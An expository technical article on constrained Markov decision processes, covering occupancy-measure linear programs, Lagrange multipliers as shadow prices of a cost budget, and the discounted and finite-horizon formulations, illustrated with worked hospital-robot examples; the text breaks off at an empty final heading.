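# Discounted, finite-horizon and average-cost constrained Markov decision processes: linear programs, multipliers and the price of future costs

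## What is a constrained Markov decision process, and what does its multiplier measure?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a model of an agent that acts repeatedly under uncertainty and tries to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost within a set limit. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) lists uses including admission control in telecommunication networks, the scheduling of hospital admissions and the maintenance of infrastructure. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns its behaviour by trial and error, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the CMDP as the prevalent way to express safety requirements. The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), and later papers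 mostly take their basic theorems from it.

The budget caps a single number, such as the expected number of collisions over a working day, but doesn't restrict when the collisions happen. The budget has a multiplier, λ, which is roughly the extra reward the agent could earn if the budget grew by one unit. Both the budget and the multiplier depend on how the model adds up costs incurred at different times, and there are three common ways to do that.

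### A robot with a collision limit

Suppose a robot carries parcels around a hospital. Its state s describes everything relevant about its present situation, including where it is, whether it has a parcel and what is in its way. In each state it picks an action a, and the pair (s, a) determines the probability of each possible next state, regardless of what happened earlier. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward r(s, a) is 1 when the robot delivers a parcel, and the cost c(s, a) is 1 when it bumps into a trolley.

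Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy, added up over time in some agreed way, and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected cost. With a budget d the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

which is also how *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out. Some papers instead require a "utility" of at least b. That is the same problem with cost equal to minus utility and d equal to −b.

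The limit applies to an expectation, so a robot with a budget of two collisions may still have five in a single run. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) criticizes CMDPs for this in a setting where each request must stay within its own budget. Boutilier and Lu, in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, consider an expected budget suitable when the same policy runs many times and savings in one run can offset overspending in another, as with advertising money. Such offsetting is much harder to defend when the harms are rare and irreversible.

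An ordinary Markov decision process, with rewards and no budget, typically has a policy that is best from every state at once. In a constrained process, whether a policy fits the budget depends on where the robot starts, so *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, fixes a starting distribution before stating the problem. It also allows policies that depend on the whole history. For discounted problems with costs bounded from below, however, Chen and colleagues report from Altman's book that stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, do at least as well.

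### Three ways to add up a stream

The rule that turns a stream of rewards or costs into one number is the criterion. The three standard ones are

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\qquad\text{(discounted total)}$$

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\qquad\text{(finite horizon)}$$

$$J_r(\pi)=\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\qquad\text{(long-run average)}$$

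and cost takes the same form with c in place of r.

The discounted total includes every future step, but multiplies the reward or cost by a discount factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts about 0.007 times as much as a collision now. The finite-horizon total counts each of the first T steps in full and nothing after them. The long-run average is the reward or cost per step over an infinite run, so a finite number of collisions doesn't change it.

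Under some unusual policies, the running average never converges. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, handle these policies pessimistically. They count reward at the lowest level to which its average keeps returning (the "lim inf" above) and cost at the highest. They prefer the average for computers and communication networks, which perform a huge number of operations in so short a time that discounting over their working life is negligible.

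### Counting visits instead of choosing actions

Under each criterion, a policy affects reward and cost only through how often it brings about each combination of state and action. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) records this: it is the weight that the policy puts on the pair (s, a), with visits counted as the criterion counts them. Under discounting, a visit at date t counts $\gamma^t$. Under the average criterion, μ(s, a) is the long-run fraction of time spent on the pair. For a finite horizon, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, keep a separate distribution for every step, because the best action may depend on how much time is left. In every case, with the finite-horizon sum running over steps as well,

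$$J_r=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_c=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

If the pair "main corridor, full speed" has weight 3 and each such step adds 0.1 expected collisions, the pair contributes 0.3 to the total cost, and this contribution is proportional to the weight.

Many authors multiply the discounted measure μ by (1−γ) so that its weights sum to 1. The budget must then be multiplied by the same factor. With γ = 0.99, a total budget of 2 becomes 0.02 per step. Kushwaha and colleagues define the measure with the factor and the totals without it, and then equate the two, so a reader who copied their formulas would have a budget wrong by a factor of 100 in this example.

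Reward and cost are linear in μ but not in the policy's action probabilities. Suppose a robot at its depot leaves for the corridor with probability 0.1 per step under a cautious policy and 0.5 under an eager one, and returns from the corridor with probability 0.5 per step under both. In the long run it spends 1/6 of its time in the corridor under the cautious policy and 1/2 under the eager one. If it tosses a fair coin at every step to decide which policy to follow, it leaves the depot with probability 0.3 and spends 3/8 of its time in the corridor, which is more than 1/3, the average for the two policies. Beutler and Ross warn in a footnote against assuming that choosing between two policies at random at every step averages their long-run results.

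Randomizing once at the start removes the difficulty. Chen and colleagues define a mixing policy as one that draws a policy at random before the first step and then follows it throughout. Its expected reward, expected cost and occupancy measure are weighted averages of those of the policies it draws from. In the discounted case, a single stationary policy produces the same averaged measure without the initial draw. The set of achievable occupancy measures is therefore convex, meaning that any weighted average of two achievable measures is also achievable.

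The agent can therefore choose μ first and work out the policy afterwards. The achievable measures satisfy a list of linear equations, which require the robot to enter each state as often as it leaves it, after adjusting for where it starts and how the criterion counts visits. Maximising a linear reward under linear equations and a linear budget is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. The linear program also works where the usual method can fail. Ordinary Markov decision processes are usually solved with Bellman's principle, which works backwards and picks the best action in each state separately. Efroni and colleagues point out that this principle can fail once there is a budget, and that the best policy may have to be random.

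### Charging for collisions

There is another route to the same optimum, which replaces the budget with a charge. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the problem becomes an ordinary unconstrained one in which the reward at each step is r − λc.

Suppose the robot has only two policies. The fast route, through the main corridor, gives 10 expected deliveries and 4 expected collisions. The slow route gives 6 expected deliveries and 1 expected collision. The budget is 2 expected collisions.

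| Policy | Reward | Cost | Reward − λ·cost at λ = 1 | at λ = 4/3 | at λ = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 | 4 | 6 | 14/3 | 4 |
| Slow route | 6 | 1 | 5 | 14/3 | 4.5 |

Always taking the fast route exceeds the budget, while always taking the slow route uses only half of it. If the robot takes the fast route with probability w, its expected cost is 4w + (1 − w), which equals the budget of 2 when w = 1/3. The best policy therefore takes the fast route with probability 1/3 and the slow route with probability 2/3, for an expected reward of 10/3 + 12/3 = 22/3, or about 7.33 deliveries.

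Now do it with charges. The dual function g(λ) is the largest value of L over all policies, here

$$g(\lambda)=\max\{\,10-2\lambda,\;\;6+\lambda\,\}.$$

Every value of g is at least as large as the constrained optimum. A policy that keeps to the budget has $J_c-d\le 0$, so the charge cannot lower its score, and including policies that break the budget cannot lower the maximum. The dual problem is to find the smallest of these upper bounds by minimising g over λ ≥ 0. The minimum is at λ = 4/3, where the two lines cross, and its value is 22/3, the same as the mixture earns. Strong duality holds when the constrained optimum and the minimum of g are equal, as they are here.

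At λ = 4/3 the two routes score the same, and so does every mixture of them. Hence the charge alone does not pick out the right policy. A robot facing a charge of 1 per collision always goes fast and has 4 collisions; at a charge of 3/2 it always goes slow and has 1; at 4/3 it has no reason to prefer any mixture to another. The missing condition is complementary slackness,

$$\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)=0,$$

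which says that the charge can be positive only if the policy spends the whole budget. It singles out the mixture with weights 1/3 and 2/3. With a budget of 5 the fast route would fit comfortably, and the same condition would force λ to zero.

Beutler and Ross's argument for the average criterion follows this pattern. They find the critical λ, at which one optimal policy of the penalised problem exceeds the cost limit and another stays below it. Since both policies are optimal at this λ, tossing a biased coin between them at each step is also optimal. As the bias shifts from the lower-cost policy to the higher-cost one, the average cost rises continuously from below the limit to above it, so some bias meets the limit exactly. In a note added in proof, they report that the robot need not randomise in more than one state, which avoids tossing a coin at every move.

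### Why λ is a price

Let V(d) be the best reward available with budget d. V never falls as d grows, because every policy that fits a smaller budget also fits a larger one. V is also concave, meaning that each further unit of budget adds at most as much reward as the one before. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove this for discounted problems in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. They average the occupancy measures of the best policy for a small budget and the best policy for a large one. Some policy has that average as its occupancy measure. Its cost fits the average of the two budgets and it earns the average of the two rewards, so the best policy for the average budget must earn at least as much.

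From strong duality one gets the slope. Let λ be a multiplier that minimises the dual function at budget d. No policy then has a penalised score $J_r-\lambda J_c$ above V(d) − λd. A policy that fits some other budget d′ has cost at most d′, so its reward is at most V(d) − λd + λd′. In other words,

$$V(d')\;\le\;V(d)+\lambda\,(d'-d)\qquad\text{for every } d'.$$

The straight line with slope λ touches the curve V at d and never passes below it. Where V has a derivative, only one line can do that, and λ is the derivative. In constrained optimisation, λ is called a shadow price. Kushwaha and colleagues call it the price of violating the constraint, though the price of a unit of budget seems more accurate, because the optimal policy doesn't violate the constraint. In the robot example, V rises by 4/3 of a delivery for each extra collision allowed, so raising the budget from 2 to 2.3 raises the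 best reward by 0.4.

To see more of the curve, let the robot also stay parked, for a reward of 0 at a cost of 0.

| Budget d | Best reward V(d) | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | any value from 6 upwards |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | any value from 4/3 to 6 |
| 2 | 22/3 | 4/3 |
| 4 | 10 | any value from 0 to 4/3 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |

The first unit of budget moves the robot from its parking bay to the slow route and adds 6 deliveries. Each of the next three units shifts some of the robot's time to the fast route and adds 4/3 of a delivery. Budget beyond 4 adds nothing. Boutilier and Lu compute such curves for every state and every number of steps remaining, and show that with a finite horizon they always consist of straight pieces. They call the slope of a piece its "bang-per-buck", and their algorithm spends the budget on the steepest pieces first. They also show that V rises in steps if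 the policy must be deterministic, and that random policies fill in the straight lines between the useful corners of those steps. With a budget of 2, our robot could make only 6 deliveries if it could not choose randomly between routes.

At d = 1 the curve has a kink, so λ is not unique. One more unit of budget raises the robot's optimal value by 4/3, one unit less lowers it by 6, and every line through the kink with a slope in between touches the curve without crossing it. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces (2026)*, which studies a different problem with the same duality structure, states the general rule that any slope between the left and right derivatives is a valid multiplier. A single reported λ can therefore mislead at a kink: a reader given only λ = 6 could overestimate the gain from a slightly larger budget by a factor of more than four. With many states there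 are many kinks, but each occurs at a single budget, so an arbitrary budget will usually miss them.

The row for d = 0 shows a different problem. No policy can have fewer than zero collisions, so none satisfies the constraint with slack, or room to spare. The Slater condition requires at least one policy to do so, and it puts an upper limit on λ. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the field's standard assumptions. With finitely many states and actions, linear programming theory guarantees strong duality without the Slater condition, as long as some policy meets the budget. The only problem at d = 0 is that the multipliers have no upper limit.

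With infinitely many actions, there may be no finite multiplier that works. If a robot has a continuous speed control and its deliveries equal the square root of its collisions, its best reward at a budget of zero is zero. The penalised problem with charge λ has the value 1/(4λ), which approaches zero as λ grows but is positive for every finite λ. Beutler and Ross also encountered the case where the lowest achievable cost exactly equals the limit, and concluded that their Lagrangian method could not treat it.

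For the infinite problems that most learning algorithms face, Paternain and colleagues use slack and the concavity of V to show that the duality gap is zero, even though the problem is not convex in the policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning (2021)* also states that this lack of convexity does not create a duality gap.

### Who sets λ

In a CMDP, the designer sets the budget d, which together with the dynamics determines the multiplier. The alternative is to choose a penalty weight by hand and train on reward minus weight times cost. Paternain and colleagues observe that varying the weight gives the same set of best trade-offs as varying the budget, but that the relation between a weight and the resulting cost is far from simple, so tuning the weight can be as hard as solving the original problem. In the robot example, raising the weight from 1 to 3/2 lowers expected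 collisions from 4 to 1, and no weight reliably gives 2.

Training methods usually search for λ as they go. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, the most practical approach is to let the policy maximise the penalised reward while λ grows whenever the cost exceeds the budget. *CLAUSE* (2025), a system that answers questions by searching a graph of facts, has separate budgets for changes to its working graph, for steps and for text tokens. Each has its own multiplier, and the update is

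$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+\rho\,(\hat C_k-\beta_k)\},$$

where $\hat C_k$ is the average cost observed, $\beta_k$ the budget and ρ a step size. Applied to the delivery robot, this rule would not settle down. Just below 4/3 the robot goes fast and λ rises; just above, it goes slow and λ falls. Müller and colleagues describe such oscillation as a general feature of these methods: a random draw from all the policies visited along the way approaches the optimum, while the latest policy need not. Their remedy is a small extra term that rewards randomness in the policy and steadies λ.

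Since λ depends on the dynamics, it can change even when the objective and the budget stay the same. Suppose the hospital widens its main corridor, so that the fast route causes 3 collisions instead of 4. With the budget still at 2, the robot takes each route half the time and makes 8 deliveries. The multiplier rises from 4/3 to (10 − 6)/(3 − 1) = 2, so at the margin the robot now gives up two deliveries for each collision it avoids, even though the corridor is safer.

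## How does the linear program work when the future is discounted?

The hospital robot in the previous section chose between routes whose total deliveries and collisions were known. A designer usually knows only what each action does at a single step. The discounted linear program uses this information to calculate the totals and find the best policy, and it also produces λ.

A smaller version of the robot example shows the whole calculation. At each step the robot is either free or jammed in a doorway, and it has two actions in each state.

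| State | Action | Expected deliveries r | Expected collisions c | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Slow | 1 | 0 | Free |
| Free | Fast | 1.8 | 0.7 | Jammed with probability 1/3, otherwise free |
| Jammed | Wait for help | 0 | 0 | Free with probability 1/3, otherwise jammed |
| Jammed | Push | 0 | 1 | Free |

The discount factor is γ = 0.9, the robot starts free, and the budget is d = 0.5 discounted collisions over the whole run.

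### The flow constraint

From here on, the occupancy measure carries the factor that makes its weights sum to 1:

$$\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\big[\,p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,p_2(s,a)+\cdots\big],$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the robot is in state s and takes action a at date t.

The weights of different states depend on one another, because the robot can only be in a state if it started there or came from somewhere. To turn this into an equation, take a state s′, add up its weights over all actions, and separate the first date from the rest:

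$$\sum_a\mu(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\Pr(s_0=s')+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s').$$

The first term is (1−γ)ρ(s′), where ρ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. For the second, note that to be in s′ at date t the robot must have been in some state s at date t−1, taken some action a there and moved to s′. Hence

$$\Pr(s_t=s')=\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,p_{t-1}(s,a).$$

Substitute this and renumber the dates so that the sum starts at zero again. One factor of γ is left over, and what remains inside the sum is μ(s, a) itself. The result is the flow constraint:

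$$\sum_a\mu(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\qquad\text{for every } s'.$$

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* derives the constraint in the same way, for an arbitrary policy. The derivation relies on the next state depending only on the present state and action, but not on how the robot picks its actions, so the constraint also holds for policies that use the whole past.

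To picture the constraint, suppose that after every step the run ends with probability 1−γ and a new run begins from ρ. Then μ(s, a) is the fraction of all steps in which the robot is in state s and takes action a. With γ = 0.9, a tenth of all steps start a new run and the rest continue the current one.

The linear program is now

$$\max_{\mu\ge0}\;\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le\bar d\;\text{ and the flow constraint},$$

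where $\bar d=(1-\gamma)d$ is the budget per step, here 0.05. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, write it in these per-step units. The designer needs the transition probabilities to set it up, and for that reason they develop a method that learns from samples instead.

### From weights back to a policy

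Every policy gives weights that satisfy the flow constraint. The program is only useful if the reverse also holds, so that any nonnegative solution x(s, a) belongs to a policy that the robot can follow. To find that policy, normalise within each state:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')}.$$

If a state has no weight at all, any choice there will do, since the robot never reaches it.

It remains to check that this stationary policy really produces the weights x. Write x(s) for the total weight of state s and $P_\pi$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under π. Treating x and ρ as rows, the flow constraint becomes

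$$x=(1-\gamma)\rho+\gamma\,x P_\pi,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=(1-\gamma)\,\rho\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}.$$

The true weights of π satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution, so they must equal x. Multiplying each x(s) by π(a|s) gives the right weight for every state-action pair. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) uses the same inverse to write the discounted cost of a stationary policy in closed form.

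Discounting guarantees that the inverse exists. The inverse equals the sum $I+\gamma P_\pi+\gamma^2P_\pi^2+\cdots$, and because the rows of each power of $P_\pi$ sum to 1, the factors $\gamma^t$ make the series converge. This holds even if the hospital has wings that the robot can never leave, or states that it visits only once. If γ were 1, the starting term would vanish from the flow constraint, and any division of the robot's time between two wings could satisfy the equations, even if the robot were locked in one of them.

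The result also extends beyond finite models. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* establishes the program and the optimality of stationary policies for countably many states and actions with a general multichain structure, meaning no assumption about which states can be reached from which others. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, prove that an optimal stationary policy exists for continuous states and some unbounded rewards, under continuity and growth conditions that a finite model meets automatically.

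### Solving for the robot

Suppose that the robot always pushes when it is jammed. It starts free, and from the free state only fast driving leads to a jam, so the flow constraint for the jammed state is

$$\mu(\text{jammed, push})=0.9\times\tfrac13\times\mu(\text{free, fast})=0.3\,\mu(\text{free, fast}).$$

Each unit of weight on fast driving therefore uses 0.7 units of budget directly and another 0.3 through later pushing, for a total of 1. The budget of 0.05 thus allows a weight of 0.05 on fast driving. Pushing then gets 0.015, and slow driving gets the remaining 0.935. The reward is 0.935 + 1.8 × 0.05 = 1.025 per step, or 10.25 discounted deliveries in total, compared with 10 for a robot that always drives slowly.

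Normalising within the free state gives a probability of 0.05/0.985, or about 5%, of driving fast at any step. But the calculation assumed that pushing beats waiting, so we use the dual program to determine whether a better policy exists.

### The dual program

Attach a price V(s′) to the flow constraint for each state and the multiplier λ to the budget. Adding the priced constraints to the objective, as Bai and colleagues also do, gives an expression in which each μ(s, a) has the coefficient

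$$r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')-V(s).$$

If any of these coefficients were positive, the expression could grow without limit as the corresponding weight grew. A finite upper bound therefore requires all of them to be zero or negative. The largest value over μ ≥ 0 then leaves only the terms without μ, and minimising what is left gives the dual:

$$\min_{V,\;\lambda\ge0}\;(1-\gamma)\sum_s\rho(s)V(s)+\lambda\bar d$$

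$$\text{subject to}\quad V(s)\ge r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')\quad\text{for every }(s,a).$$

For a fixed λ, these are the ordinary Bellman inequalities for a robot that receives reward r − λc at each step and has no budget. The smallest V that satisfies them is the best discounted score obtainable from each state. The budget thus adds one number, λ, to a standard problem. The penalty λc is part of the reward, so it is discounted too, and a collision at date t lowers the discounted score by $\lambda\gamma^t$.

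For the robot, the solution is λ = 0.5, V(free) = 10 and V(jammed) = 8.5.

| State and action | Right-hand side of the inequality | V(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Free, slow | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 10 |
| Free, fast | 1.8 − 0.35 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 8.5 = 10 | 10 |
| Jammed, push | −0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Jammed, wait | 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 8.5 = 8.1 | 8.5 |

All four inequalities hold, and the dual objective is 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.025. The policy found above also earns 1.025. No policy within the budget can earn more than the objective value of a feasible dual solution, so the policy and this dual solution are both optimal, and the guess about pushing was right.

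An optimal μ can put weight only on actions for which the inequality holds with equality. Waiting falls short of equality by 0.4, so it gets no weight. Slow and fast driving both reach equality, so the inequality doesn't determine the split between them, and the 5% has to come from μ.

The value of λ depends on an action's later consequences as well as its immediate reward and cost. Driving fast for one step immediately adds 0.8 deliveries and 0.7 collisions compared with driving slowly, or about 1.14 deliveries per collision. But it can also cause a jam, in which the robot loses a step of work and has another collision while freeing itself. With those consequences included, one fast step adds 0.5 deliveries and 1 collision. Calculating λ from the immediate rewards and costs alone would therefore overestimate it by more than a factor of two.

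### Units

The program above measures reward and cost per step. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) omits the factor (1−γ) everywhere. In those units the robot's weights sum to 10, its budget is 0.5 and its reward is 10.25. The multiplier λ is still 0.5, because it is a ratio of reward to cost and both are scaled by the same factor. Chen and colleagues also normalise the value function, which would change the robot's values to 1 and 0.85 but leave λ the same.

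Mixing the conventions scales the multiplier incorrectly. Suppose the reward is a total but the budget is per step. Raising the per-step budget by 0.01 allows 0.1 more discounted collisions in total and adds 0.05 deliveries, so the reported multiplier is 5, which is too large by a factor of 1/(1−γ). With per-step reward and a total budget, the multiplier is 0.05, which is too small by the same factor.

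Either number is correct for the program that produced it. The error appears when someone uses the number to train a policy on r − λc. With λ = 5, the robot would never drive fast and would leave its budget unused. With λ = 0.05, it would always drive fast and accumulate 7.7 discounted collisions, about fifteen times the budget.

### One budget, at most one coin

The robot has two states with two actions each, but it randomises in only one state. A process without budgets has an optimal policy that is deterministic, and each budget requires at most one additional random choice.

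This is because a linear program that has an optimal solution has one at a corner of the feasible region, and a corner has no more nonzero variables than the program has constraints. With |S| states and K budgets, that makes at most |S| + K positive weights. A policy that visits every state needs at least one in each, so at most K are left for extra actions. The same limit holds if the policy never visits some states, because their flow constraints reduce to 0 = 0 for all the actions in use and can be dropped. The robot's solution has three positive weights, the maximum for two states and one budget.

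Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, quote the precise result from Altman's book, which is that some optimal policy uses at most K extra actions in total, where every action beyond the first in a state counts as extra. With K = 2, the robot might mix three actions in one state or two actions in each of two states.

The count refers to entries in the policy, so a robot following a stationary policy with one random choice may still toss its coin thousands of times. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that there is always an optimal policy that becomes deterministic and stationary after some date, and that randomisation before that date adds at most K actions in total. In the example, the robot can toss a fair coin once, at the start. It drives fast for one step on heads and slowly on tails, and from then on it always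 drives slowly and pushes if jammed. The expected cost is 0.5, which is exactly the budget, and the reward is 10.25. This policy has the same occupancy measure as the one that drives fast 5% of the time forever, but all of its risk falls in the first step.

Some designers would prefer a policy that makes no random choices. The blog post on the reward hypothesis points out that customers and regulators may not accept decisions made at random, but it also proves that deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The proof turns a map into a decision process in which the agent receives a reward each time it leaves one chosen city. A deterministic policy then has a particular discounted total if and only if it tours every city exactly once per cycle, and deciding whether such a tour exists is a well-known hard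 problem. Feinberg and colleagues show that a deterministic stationary policy can be optimal when the starting state and all transitions are spread over a continuum, so that no single state has positive probability. Roughly speaking, the policy can then use tiny differences between states in place of random choices.

### What the starting distribution does

The best policy depends on ρ because the cost limit applies to an average over starting states, so a policy can have a high cost from one state if its cost from another is low. Zadorojniy and Shwartz add that for some starting states, there may be no policy that meets the constraints.

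In the dual, ρ appears only in the objective. For a fixed λ, the best V is the same wherever the robot starts, so ρ can influence the choice of actions only by changing λ or the probabilities of tied actions. Both change if the robot starts jammed with the same budget. It then always drives slowly and pushes with probability only 2/7, and λ is 1.5.

Tercan and Ozay use the dual to estimate the effect of a new start without solving the program again. The old V and λ still satisfy the inequalities, so inserting the new ρ in the objective gives an upper bound on the new optimum. For the jammed robot, this bound is 8.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 8.75 deliveries, while the true optimum is 8.25. In their tests on 100 randomly generated processes, each with 100 states and two constraints, the median gap was below 0.3% of the true value even for the starts furthest from the original one. But the old policy can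 still break the constraints from a new start, even when the bound is good. In their simulation of a pendulum with an energy limit, the policy computed for upright starts broke the limit from most other starts.

They also bound how far μ, V and λ can move, in proportion to the change in ρ. They state this bound for changes of any size, but it can't hold in general. Suppose the robot starts jammed with probability q. As q passes 1/2, the cost of pushing every time exceeds the budget and λ jumps from 0.5 to 1.5, however small the step in q. The bound seems to hold only while the optimal policy keeps using the same set of actions.

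### How the policy moves with the budget

The budget appears on the right-hand side of the primal and in the objective of the dual, but not in the Bellman inequalities. A dual solution (V, λ) therefore stays feasible when the budget changes, and it stays optimal as long as the same actions can use up the new budget.

Zadorojniy and Shwartz turn this into a theorem about policies. If we change only the probabilities with which an optimal policy chooses among the actions it already uses in each state, the new policy is optimal for a budget equal to its own cost, provided it still satisfies any constraints that were not binding. When only one budget binds, there is one probability to adjust, and moving it from 0 to 1 gives an optimal policy for every budget between the costs of the policies at 0 and 1.

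The robot that starts free has a single such range, from no collisions up to the 7.69 of a robot that always drives fast.

| Budget d | Probability of driving fast when free | Total reward | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.051 | 10.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.213 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.588 | 12.5 | 0.5 |

The reward rises linearly, but the probability of driving fast rises at an increasing rate. A robot that drives fast more often spends more time jammed, so adding the same weight to fast driving takes a larger increase in probability each time.

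When the robot starts jammed, the solution has two budget ranges. Below a budget of 1, the robot always drives slowly when free and uses any extra budget to push more often when jammed, with λ = 1.5. At exactly 1, it pushes every time and no longer chooses at random in either state. Above 1, it uses extra budget to drive fast more often, so the random choice moves to the free state, and λ is 0.5. The policy changes smoothly as the budget passes 1, but the multiplier jumps.

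Zadorojniy and Shwartz caution that this smoothness isn't guaranteed. A policy very close to an optimal one may not be optimal for what it spends if it uses an action that the original policy avoided, and the best policy for that budget may be quite different from both. A milder case is a robot that starts free and occasionally waits in a jam. It spends slightly less than before, but it could earn more with the same spending by always pushing and instead driving fast a little less often.

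Iyer and Hemachandra (2010), in *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies in some constrained discounted cost models*, analyse how the stationary random policies change with the cost limit. They use this analysis to improve the algorithm from *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* for computing policies that stop randomising after a certain date.

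## What changes when the process ends?

In the discounted problem, the robot always had an infinite future ahead, so one rule for each state was enough. If its shift lasts only T steps, the best action can depend on the time left, so the linear program needs separate variables for the same state at different steps.

### One layer of weights per step

Number the steps h = 1, …, T, and let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the probability that the robot is in state s and takes action a at step h. The program is

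$$\max_{\mu\ge0}\;\sum_{h=1}^{T}\sum_{s,a}\mu_h(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{h=1}^{T}\sum_{s,a}\mu_h(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,$$

$$\sum_a\mu_1(s,a)=\rho(s),\qquad \sum_a\mu_{h+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,\mu_h(s,a)\quad\text{for }h=1,\dots,T-1.$$

*A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) uses this program for tasks that repeat in episodes of fixed length, such as delivering goods. The last equation carries the probability from each step to the next without loss, so the weights of each step sum to 1. Normalising the weights within each state gives the policy, as before, but this is now done separately for every step.

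The program has T|S||A| variables and T|S| flow constraints, T times as many of each as the discounted program. With 100 states, 5 actions and a shift of 1,000 steps, that is 500,000 variables instead of 500. This increase matters to anyone who approximates the long-run average with a long horizon. Efroni and colleagues expect the program to require too much computation for large state spaces, so they also study methods that search for λ.

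These methods rely on the dual. With a price $V_h(s)$ on each flow constraint and λ on the budget, it is

$$\min_{V,\;\lambda\ge0}\;\sum_s\rho(s)V_1(s)+\lambda d$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad V_h(s)\ge r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V_{h+1}(s'),\qquad V_{T+1}=0.$$

In the discounted dual, the same V appears on both sides of each inequality, but with a finite horizon $V_h$ depends only on $V_{h+1}$. For a fixed λ, we can therefore start from zero after the last step and compute the values backwards in a single pass. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the computational advantage of multiplier methods over solving linear programs.

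### A three-step shift

Take the robot from the previous section, which can be free or jammed, and give it a shift of three steps with no discounting. It starts free and has a budget of 0.42 expected collisions for the whole shift. The multiplier turns out to be λ = 8/7, or about 1.14, and the backward pass gives these scores:

| Step | Free, slow | Free, fast | Jammed, wait | Jammed, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
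| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.14 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.33 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.44 | – | – |

Slow and fast driving tie only at step 3. The robot therefore drives slowly for two steps and then drives fast with probability 0.6, which uses 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 collisions. It makes 3.48 deliveries, and the dual objective is also 3 + 0.42 × 8/7 = 3.48, so both solutions are optimal.

The robot saves its whole budget for the last step because a jam there has no later consequences. A fast last step adds 0.8 deliveries and 0.7 collisions, so λ is the ratio of the immediate reward to the immediate cost, about 1.14. In the discounted problem, the later consequences of a jam lowered λ to 0.5.

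Under a stationary policy, the robot can't hold off driving fast until the end of the shift. If it waits out its jams and drives fast with the same probability at every step, it makes only 3.30 deliveries on the same budget. The best policy doesn't always make fast driving more likely as time runs out. With a budget of 1, the robot drives fast with probability 0.29 at step 1, never at step 2, and always at step 3. After a jam at step 1, it can push itself free in time for step 3, but a jam at step 2 would make it miss step 3, which is now its most productive step.

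### A limit for every step

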